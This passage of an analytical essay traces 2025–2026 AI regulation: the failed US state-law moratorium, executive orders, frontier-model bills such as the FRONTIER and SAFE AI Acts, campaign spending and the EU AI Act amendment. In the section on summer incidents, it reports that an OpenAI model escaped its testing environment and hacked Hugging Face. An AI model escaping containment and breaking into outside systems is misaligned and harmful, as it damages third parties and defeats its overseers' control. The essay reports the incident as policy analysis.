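People who agreed on little else objected to the clause. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the House bill without noticing the clause, accused its backers of "destroying federalism for 10 years". The Republican senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren also opposed it. According to Transformer, 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, urged Congress to drop it. Forty state attorneys general and many child-safety groups warned that it would block state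 laws against sexual deepfakes and harmful chatbots.

Cruz and Blackburn then agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on children's safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness. But a state could keep such a law only if it put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn decided that this left children and Tennessee's musicians exposed and withdrew from the deal within about a day. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

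That count exaggerates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to remove the clause because it was already lost. Still, Republican leaders could not assemble a majority for any version of it, even with 53 Senate seats and a vice president to break ties.

Opponents of regulation usually want Congress to do nothing, and that is usually what happens. The moratorium, however, required a law, so inaction hurt the side that argued for innovation and warned about China. The moratorium's opponents also had an easier task than most coalitions. Junk and Rasmussen found that lobbying camps tend to do better when they share one frame, and this camp had at least two (protect children, and respect the states). But its members only had to agree to delete a paragraph, not write a rule they could all accept.

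The patchwork frame might have fared better with a national standard attached.

### The executive order of December 2025

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, and gave up in early December. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order that pursued the same goal without Congress. It described AI as a race with adversaries and state regulation as a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. It directed White House officials to draft a bill that would override state AI laws.

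The order barred the officials from including state child-safety laws in that bill, evidently because the summer's opponents had made it too politically damaging to appear to be against protecting children. Those opponents had not changed the administration's view of safety rules for frontier models, which the order treated as a burden.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order's effect depended on lawsuits, grants and intimidation. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month, and Illinois passed its audit law the following summer. The order may have discouraged legislators in other states from introducing bills, which a count of enacted laws would not show. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that federal officials were opposing state regulation even as a consensus formed around requiring companies to publish safety frameworks.

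### The case for the race frame and Abiri's answer

The race frame appealed to officials for reasons beyond company profits. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armies, spy on people and spread propaganda. If AI becomes that important to military and intelligence power, a democracy that slows down alone gives an advantage to a government that will misuse it. Company leaders who worried about safety made the same argument. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Congress in 2023 that AI posed grave threats to national security within two or three years, but that pausing American work would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values".

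People who hold this view can also quote China's leader, Xi Jinping, who told officials in 2018 to take "the high ground" in core AI technologies. How far China is racing toward the same goal is disputed, but its government clearly does not regard AI as an ordinary industry.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts that AI raises real security problems and asks whether dropping safety rules would solve them. He calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if a lead gained through speed lasts, safety rules slow companies substantially, and being first without safeguards leaves a country safer.

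Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If leads disappear that fast, a country gives up lasting protection for a temporary advantage. This is a good argument against expecting a permanent lead. But if Chinese companies can match a dangerous capability within months, an American rule that keeps it off the market delays the danger by only months, unless China adopts a similar rule. A defender of the race could add that a short lead may be enough if AI speeds up AI research, because the leader's advantage would then compound.

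Second, Abiri argues that well-designed rules often help innovation, and he credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. The economic evidence is more mixed. Some environmental rules prompted inventions, but venture deals in Europe fell after the GDPR. But Abiri doesn't need such a strong claim to defend light rules, since a duty to publish a safety plan probably costs a leading company very little.

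The third point takes up much of the article. Abiri expects unregulated AI to worsen cyberattacks and disinformation first, then to help small groups with biological weapons, and finally to produce systems that nobody can control. Racing does not confine these dangers to one country, since criminals and foreign governments can misuse an American model too. A supporter of the race could reply that American rules do nothing about misuse of a Chinese model. Both points are right, so the dispute is often about whether the two governments could restrain themselves together. Abiri thinks the race frame makes that harder, because each government cites the other as a reason not to regulate.

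He finds a similar pattern in Beijing, which dropped blanket licensing from its 2023 rules on generative AI, though he concedes that the evidence about Chinese motives is circumstantial. He says the race frame lasts because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories. That is also hard to establish from public statements, because people who sincerely feared China would have said much the same things.

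### Mythos as a focusing event

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company did not release it to the public. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the White House had spent the preceding months dismissing warnings about national security risks from AI and trying to override state safety laws. After the announcement, he writes, senior officials talked of balancing innovation and safety, and even considered requiring companies to get approval before releasing a frontier model, much as drug makers must.

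At the start of June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models for hacking ability before release. On June 12 the administration went much further, using export-control law to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a public model in the same class as Mythos. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no practical way to separate its users by nationality, so the order effectively took the model off the market.

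The administration had called safety rules a threat to American leadership, but it had now pulled a leading American product. Bullock doesn't judge whether the decision was wise, because that depends on how serious the vulnerability behind it was. He objects to the method, because the government was caught by surprise, stretched a law written for other purposes, and gave the company no due process. A start-up investor who opposed SB 1047 in 2024 could make the same complaint, because a company can plan for a licensing law but not for a surprise order.

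Mythos fits the pattern of a focusing event better than most examples. The change came within weeks of the announcement, and safety advocates already had remedies prepared, many of them tested in the states. But nobody was hurt, and the warning came from the model's own developer, which could gain from a reputation for both power and caution. Mythos mainly changed what officials believed about the danger, which in Chong and Druckman's terms is a change in a value. It is therefore poor evidence that the precaution frame itself persuaded officials, since those who had discounted the same argument in March accepted much of it after seeing what the model could do.

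The National Security Agency also became the main AI tester, and in October the director of national intelligence took charge of AI risk. Baumgartner and Jones would expect this change of venue once people began to see AI as a weapon as well as an industry. The change was incomplete, however, because the Commerce Department would run most of the proposed federal schemes, and Bullock notes that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, showed no public sign of taking AI safety concerns more seriously.

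### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, and wrote that Mythos had persuaded her. On June 4 they released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

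Companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. In exchange, states would be barred for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

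The sponsors' statements combined frames that opposing sides had used a year earlier. Obernolte said the draft promoted innovation, protected Americans and kept the United States in the lead. Trahan said it addressed the dangers of AI "without smothering American innovation", using the same verb the AI Action Plan had used to criticize bureaucracy. Both sponsors could claim some success with this language, but it couldn't settle how much state law the bill would displace.

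Bullock considered the draft the best federal proposal to date, mainly because of its audit provisions. Under Illinois's law, a company chooses and pays its auditor, and the statute gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules. Bullock expects auditors to compete for customers by being lenient. The draft would have let a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), license auditors, revoke licenses and set rules on conflicts of interest. He also found that, under the draft, a company might have no duty to act on a damning audit report.

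Still, he thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, because nobody could tell how much state law it would override. No earlier preemption statute had used the draft's phrase "specifically regulating". Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but would also displace a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on labeling AI-generated content. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the bill turned a floor for state laws into a ceiling.

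The draft partly addressed the complaint about start-ups. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, whereas the state laws put some basic duties on smaller ones. This threshold would have answered the worry that a small company adapting a large model could fall under the law by accident.

On July 23 the sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. The revisions show which objections had worked.

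- The bill would override only state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, noted that it generally left states free to regulate how people use AI. FAI called the bill unusually promising.
- The definition of catastrophic risk became narrower. The June draft could have counted many small harms that added up to more than 50 deaths or injuries. Rep. Trahan's office's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires them to come from a "single incident", as the state laws do.
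- The three-year limit on preemption disappeared. ARI objected that this would tie the states' hands permanently, and at once, although the federal audit market would take years to build.

Supporters continued to combine the precaution and competitiveness frames. In an endorsement reproduced by Capitol Releases, one group praised the bill for protecting Americans while preserving the US lead in AI. By this point hardly anyone was arguing against all federal rules, and companies were using the patchwork argument to bargain, offering to accept federal oversight if it replaced the states'.

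### The summer's incidents and the September talks

Over the summer, AI models began breaking into real companies' systems. According to the office of Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, cited that case and the Fable 5 order in support of a bill to require a guaranteed way of shutting models down. In October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he also favored a kill switch.

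SB 1047 had included a shutdown rule, and its critics said the bill would kill open-source AI. The main change since then was that a model had escaped, and the idea of a shutdown rule now had Republican sponsors in Congress.

In the Senate, Republican Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating a broader bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Gold reported on September 10 that senators might introduce it the following week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026), but within a day reported that they disagreed over how far it should go (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026).

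The senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, a "duty of care", according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Reasonable care had been the central duty in the bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier. The draft would also let the government block models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

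Safety groups answered on September 16 in a letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026). They cited the summer's incidents, said that "our national security" was at stake, and called for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits. They acknowledged that American laboratories were "global leaders in innovation", but said this did not qualify them to write their own safety rules. National security, the best argument for leaving the companies alone in 2025, had become one of the best arguments for regulating them a year later, and both sides were describing the technology in the same terms. The groups also asked Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones, rejecting the bargain the senators were working on.

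A week later Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until new federal safety rules were in place, as Associated Press' *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026) reports. As under the strong precautionary principle, developers would bear the burden of waiting. Whatever its chances of passing, the bill made the Thune and Klobuchar draft look moderate.

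By October 9, the Senate bill was a long way from a deal, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. Many Democrats would not accept preemption, while Adam Thierer, who wrote *Permissionless Innovation*, said there would be no national framework without it. Neither side still denied that frontier models were dangerous enough to regulate, but that agreement was not enough to produce a bill.

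The White House again acted on its own on October 4, when Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force would consult consumers, religious groups and AI companies, among others, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". By December it had also given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, while Illinois's audit requirement does not begin until 2028.

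### Calls for a slower pace and the charge of capture

In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. Some of them had earlier warned Congress about losing to China. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, responded with a bill that would have CAISI track how well AI systems develop their successors, according to his office.

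Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause, so his position was less of a reversal of his 2023 testimony than it first appears.

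The race frame still matters for a plan like this. If American companies lead by six months and must wait 90 days at each large jump in ability, two waits would erase their lead, assuming Chinese companies never wait and the Americans do nothing useful in the meantime. The plan is therefore much safer if China agrees to something similar, or if companies spend the waits on work they would have had to do anyway.

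David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had promoted the race with China, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is worth considering because in October Politico had published a bill that Anthropic was privately circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous model. Hashim edits Transformer, which generally favors strong safety rules, so the criticism came from people who had wanted to see Anthropic as an ally.

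That draft looks like a company's attempt to head off a harsher rule by backing a mild one. It is weaker evidence for Sacks's version of capture, in which rules shut out smaller rivals, because a wait that applies only to much stronger models first affects the few companies that have them. The wait could help those companies later by holding back rivals that reach the same level, but it would not affect a small start-up for years. Sacks's argument would be stronger against a licensing fee or a paperwork duty that applied to everyone.

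OpenAI's language changed as well. In March 2025 the company warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". In December 2026 its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for standards to make sure that people "remain in control of the future". Both messages may be sincere, but the second came after OpenAI's own model had escaped, when opposing all regulation would have been hard to defend.

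### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Their largest network of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns), Leading the Future, opposes strict state rules and drew much of its money from OpenAI's investors and one of the company's executives. The rival network, Public First, supports candidates who favor safety rules and received $20 million from Anthropic.

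Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) analyzed the spending for The Intercept. As summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), it found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. About 42 percent of that, $21.3 million, was spent for or against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher.

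Bores's defeat was the clearest success for the industry's spending, but it is weak evidence that the innovation framing persuaded voters. An early advertisement against Bores attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for immigration authorities, and had nothing to do with innovation. Lasher was also a strong candidate who had worked for the retiring incumbent. Bores said that the spending had helped "elevate the issue of AI".

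The AI groups put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested races in the general election. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and reported $34 million in cash left. One reason may be that its label had become a liability with voters, who were mostly worried about AI.

The AI super PACs did poorly in November. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans they backed lost, and that Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a combined total of $250 million for crypto and AI groups. It finds that they won the races that were never in doubt, but that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

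Public First had an interest in that conclusion, and there is a more ordinary explanation. Democrats won control of Congress, so anyone who backed Republicans in close races was likely to lose. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, finds that opposition to data centers helped shape key races, but voters who oppose data centers do not necessarily support safety testing. Win counts also don't measure deterrence, which may have been the main purpose of the spending. Spending $21 million on the sponsor of one state law warns every other legislator who is thinking of writing one. If the aim was to frighten Congress, the bills of the next few weeks suggest that it failed.

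### The bills of November and December

Three proposals for regulating frontier models were before Congress by early December 2026, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table shows how the bargain over state laws has changed since June.

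| Proposal in 2026 | Who would check companies | What would happen to state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Federally licensed private auditors | No state laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Private auditors | Federal rules override state rules on audits, incidents and risk disclosure, with no end date |
| Thune and Klobuchar talks (September) | The commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable steps | Federal law overrides state AI laws |
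| Revised FRONTIER Act (by December) | Private auditors | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act (December) | Private auditors, with federal approval before release | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft (December) | Government evaluators inside companies | Stronger state laws survive |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a licensing bill that Hashim and colleagues say would write the administration's existing practice into law. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least strict and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, is the strictest. It would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to outsiders. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models become more capable, which could in effect stop the company from handing all its research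 over to AI.

The patchwork frame had almost disappeared from these texts. In November, Rep. Sara Jacobs and her colleagues released an outline, which she called "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy said it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Greene had made the same states' rights argument against the moratorium, and Maloy, a Republican, was now using it to support federal regulation.

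Democrats began moving away from preemption before the election results were known. Jacobs and Beyer described their bill in early October, when they already disliked preemption, and about a week later Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework that did not mention it. The election may still explain the change, since Democrats who were about to control Congress no longer needed to offer preemption to win Republican votes, and they may have been counting on a victory that forecasters thought likely.

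Dropping preemption weakened Republican support for Trahan's new version. Obernolte, who had spent months seeking a Democratic partner for a bill that included preemption, was not formally a sponsor. Only the SAFE AI Act draft had a Republican sponsor, and it had just one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. The draft would give the government emergency power to halt models almost at once, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law, so a bill signed in early 2027 would not fully apply until the second half of 2028.

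## The European Union's AI Act and its amendment

The European Union already had a binding AI law while Congress was still negotiating. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the first rules applied from February 2025. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's central duties, and an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them.

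The Act had always relied on both the precaution and competitiveness frames. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes it as a law that addresses the risks of AI and "positions Europe to play a leading role globally".

The Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and reading employees' emotions at work. The high-risk tier covers AI in listed fields, such as hiring, credit and education, and AI used as a safety component in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. In the third tier, companies mostly have to disclose that a chatbot is a machine or that an image is artificial. The Act leaves everything else, such as spam filters, largely alone. General-purpose models have separate rules, and a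 dispute over those rules almost stopped the Act from passing.

### The 2023 dispute over general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal covered uses of AI but did not cover the underlying models. After ChatGPT came out, the Parliament voted in June 2023 to put duties on developers of foundation models, the general-purpose systems that other companies build products on. Soon afterward, about 150 European companies signed a letter warning that the Act would jeopardize Europe's "competitiveness and technological sovereignty".

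In November, France, Germany and Italy turned against binding rules for these models. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the change surprised the Parliament's negotiators, who reportedly walked out of a November 9 meeting two hours early. In a joint paper, the three governments called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", under which developers would publish a description of each model's abilities and limits and would at first face no penalties (Inquirer, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023).

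The governments argued that the danger lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, also appealed to competitiveness, saying that Europe had to regulate applications "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide".

There was also a competitiveness argument for regulating models. If the law covers only applications, a small European company that builds a hiring tool on an American model is responsible for its supplier's mistakes, even though it cannot inspect or repair the model.

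*Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) quotes the German conservative Axel Voss as saying the Parliament could not accept the three governments' proposal. Voss argued that even minimal self-regulation would have to cover transparency and cybersecurity, which the Act already required. A critic on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) wrote that the proposed codes would be a declaration of "lofty ethical principles" that nobody outside the companies would check.

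Two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied hard for the governments' position. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence, reports that Mistral was about two months old when it met a senior Commission official. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022 and in that role had called for more regulation, even if Europe ended up with different rules from the United States. He later held shares in Mistral and helped start the companies' letter against the Act. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. The company argued in its lobbying papers for regulating only applications, and the German government adopted that position.

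This sequence makes it likely that the companies influenced their governments. But the German economy ministry also had its own interest. In April 2023, before most of those meetings, an internal memo recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because of the press coverage. The companies were probably lobbying officials who already wanted a national champion. O's reversal also shows that a person's choice of frame can follow their interests.

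Negotiators settled the dispute in December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, respect copyright law and summarize the model's training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The three governments had wanted codes to replace such rules, but the codes became a way to help developers follow them.

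Observers disagreed about who had won. The Brussels news service Agence Europe thought the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. Corporate Europe Observatory thought the companies had won, because negotiators had deleted most of the binding duties in the Parliament's version and only the very largest models faced more than transparency rules. The heads of Mistral and Aleph Alpha both said they could accept the result. These judgments use different baselines. The companies lost compared with the codes without penalties that the three governments had asked for, but gained a great deal compared with the Parliament's text of June 2023.

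The national champions did not develop as their supporters had hoped. In 2024, almost a year before the Act's duties for large general models applied, Aleph Alpha moved away from competing to build them, and its head said that a European language model was not enough of a business. Mistral kept building them, but within weeks of the deal it announced a partnership with Microsoft. Both decisions suggest that money and computing power limited these companies more than the Act did.

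### The Draghi report and the competitiveness agenda

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He argued that Europe had fallen behind the United States mainly in technology, and called for €750 to 800 billion of extra investment a year. Draghi blamed scarce capital, expensive energy and a divided market as well as regulation. He counted about 100 EU laws on technology and criticized overlaps between the GDPR and the AI Act.

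AI Now Institute's *Situating the Current Political Moment* objects that the Draghi report's broader claims for AI, such as that it is key to defending Europe's social model, are "largely asserted". This criticism concerns the benefits of AI, so Draghi's complaint about overlapping rules could be right even if he expected too much from the technology.

The Commission drew its program from Draghi's report. In January 2025 it promised to cut companies' reporting burdens by at least 25 percent, and by 35 percent for smaller ones. In February it announced that it would withdraw its 2022 proposal on AI liability, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement. Voss, who was guiding the proposal through the Parliament, objected that dropping it would mainly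 help big technology companies. People harmed by AI still have to rely largely on national rules of fault and proof, which differ between countries, although the Commission had promoted the GDPR as a remedy for this kind of variation.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the new direction a "deregulatory pivot" that might benefit Europe but could also weaken democratic oversight and the EU's standing as a regulator. It added that critics could dismiss the rules as bureaucratic overreach if there is no plan to build up European AI.

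On July 3, 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, urged the Commission to pause key parts of the AI Act for two years. A Commission spokesperson said the next day that there would be no pause. In September Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood, and in November the Commission proposed postponing those rules.

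The Commission had therefore framed its agenda mainly around competitiveness for months while still refusing to delay the Act. Something else seems to have changed between July and November, possibly involving the technical standards that were supposed to tell companies how to comply.

### The code of practice

The rules for general-purpose models state what developers must do but give few details on how to do it. Independent experts wrote a code of practice to supply those details, with comments from about a thousand participants. It has chapters on transparency, copyright and, for the most powerful models, safety and security.

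Nearly every group objected to some part of the drafts. Technology companies said the code went beyond the Act, and the US government urged the Commission to reject it. Rights groups complained that one draft made it optional for developers to assess risks to fundamental rights. Publishers and artists thought the copyright chapter was too weak. The experts finished on July 10, 2025, more than two months late and about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

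Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral had joined the call for a pause a week earlier, but it also signed once there was guidance on how to follow the rules.

The code resembles what France, Germany and Italy proposed in 2023, because signing is voluntary. But a company that doesn't sign must still show that it obeys the law. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports that enforcement became possible on August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

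### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission published its amendment on November 19, 2025, as part of a package that also covered data protection law. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) says the aim was to strengthen competitiveness and reduce burdens while keeping the same level of protection. It explains that standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, and that these delays would raise companies' costs and slow innovation.

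The Commission estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million in administrative costs. Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of 1 percent of the investment Draghi wanted each year, so the savings could not do much for Europe's competitiveness. The estimate leaves out the value of clearer rules, which is harder to measure. The Commission did not prepare a full impact assessment because it considered the changes "technical in nature" and thought there were no policy options worth comparing.

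Rights groups rejected that description. Shortly before the proposal came out, 127 civil society organizations and unions called the planned package the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. They and the Commission disagreed partly over whether this was a political decision at all. The Commission's position fits Baumgartner and Jones's account, in which calling a subject technical discourages outsiders from joining in.

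The groups had a good argument about the delay, because someone rejected by a faulty hiring system in 2027 does not get the Act's protection retroactively. Some systems may also escape the duties for much longer. The Act exempts models already on sale when the rules start, so a later start exempts more systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the adopted amendment, explains that a company can keep selling units of such a model as long as its design does not change significantly. A company that launches a hiring system in November 2027 could therefore sell the same version to private employers for years.

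Vera Lúcia Raposo criticized the amendment from the opposite direction. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" because they gained time without correcting the rules.

The Parliament and the Council changed the proposal in both directions.

| Issue | Commission's proposal | Adopted law |
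|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | When standards or other support were ready, with a final deadline | Fixed dates: December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Systems in high-risk fields that developers judge not to be high-risk | No registration | Registration with fewer details |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies' duty passes to the Commission and governments | Companies must support training but need not guarantee a result |
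| AI in machinery | Stays under the Act's main high-risk rules | Moves to the EU's machinery law, with consistent requirements due by August 2028 |
| "Nudification" apps, which make fake sexual images of real people | No ban | Ban from December 2, 2026 |

The high-risk duties had been due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products, so the delays are 16 and 12 months respectively. According to Mondaq (2026), a disagreement over the list of product laws pushed agreement back from late April. The Parliament approved the agreement on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026).

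### What explains the delay

The missing standards were a real problem. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the dates. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies for high-risk standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, after the Commission had refused to pause the Act but before it proposed a pause. The first standard appeared only in October 2026.

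The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models started on time, three weeks after developers received a code that explained them. The duties for high-risk systems had no equivalent guidance, and lawmakers postponed them. This is what one would expect if missing guidance caused the delay.

Late standards can't explain the rest of the amendment, though. It lightened training duties, required fewer registration details and gave companies with up to 750 employees some of the concessions that the Act had made for smaller firms, and none of these changes depends on standards. The delay is also partly connected to industry, because companies' own experts do much of the work on standards, but that is not evidence that anyone stalled on purpose.

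The United States also put pressure on the EU. Vice President Vance criticized European technology rules in Paris in February 2025, and in August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. In early November the *Financial Times* reported that the Commission was considering a pause under pressure from Washington and large technology companies.

Domestic industry explains the content of the amendment better than trade pressure does, though trade pressure may have made the Commission more willing to reopen the Act. If trade pressure had been decisive, the biggest American developers should have gained the most. They did benefit from the delay to the high-risk rules, but the general-purpose rules, which apply mostly to American companies, stayed almost unchanged and became enforceable on schedule. The amendment also gave the Commission's AI Office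 more power over systems built into the largest online platforms. The clearest special treatment went to the machinery industry, in which Europe is strong.

The Parliament had also moved to the right in the 2024 election. The center-right European People's Party and the groups to its right won about 375 of the 720 seats, which made it easier to pass a business-friendly law without the center-left. But 423 members voted for the amendment, so at least some liberals or members further left must have supported it. The Parliament also insisted on keeping some duties the Commission had wanted to drop. The election probably made the amendment easier to pass, but it does not explain why the Commission proposed it in November 2025.

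The competitiveness frame therefore had a narrower role. Companies asked for a pause on competitiveness grounds in July 2025 and did not get one. But the frame influenced the Commission's response when the standards failed to arrive. The Commission could have written its own technical specifications, which the Act allows, or proposed only a short delay. Instead it proposed a long delay with other concessions, and justified the package as a gain for competitiveness. As with REACH, the argument about costs changed the law's terms but left its main structure in place.

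### Why lawmakers banned one use of AI in the same amendment

The ban on nudification apps entered the amendment after users of the social network X, around the start of 2026, used its chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualized images. The Commission opened an investigation that January, and by the end of March both the Council and the Parliament had added a ban to their versions of the amendment. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

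The scandal fits the pattern of a focusing event, since the Commission published its proposal almost ten weeks before it opened the investigation, and the proposal contained nothing on the subject. Adding to the amendment was also much faster than passing a separate bill would have been. Companies wanted the amendment passed before the high-risk duties started in August, so a popular addition was hard to oppose.

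Competitiveness was a weak argument against this ban, because a country that refuses to make fake sexual images gives up nothing of value to its rivals. Supporters did not need the precaution frame, because identifiable people had already been harmed.

The innovation argument still influenced the wording. Under the regulation, the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. A general image generator violates the ban only if it foreseeably and reproducibly produces the banned material and lacks reasonable safeguards. Consensual images and cartoonish depictions remain legal. Lawmakers accepted that a broader ban could have caught useful products.

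Discrimination by a hiring system is a much less visible harm. A rejected applicant seldom knows that software made the decision, and proving bias usually takes data on many applicants. Opponents of postponing the rules for these systems could not name a particular victim. In the United States, the 2025 executive order on state AI laws made a similar distinction, directing officials to leave child-safety laws out of their preemption bill.

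Visible victims explain only part of the outcome. The general-purpose rules survived the amendment even though they deal partly with catastrophes that have never happened. The companies that pay to comply with those rules are mostly American. Grok also belongs to an American company, so lawmakers could have banned nudification either because the victims were visible or because few European companies would have to pay. A better test is a harm with identifiable victims that is expensive for European industry to prevent. Machinery comes closest. A faulty machine can visibly injure a worker, yet manufacturers persuaded lawmakers to take machinery out of the Act's main rules. Workers still have some protection, because the machinery law applies and the Commission must add AI requirements to it by August 2028.
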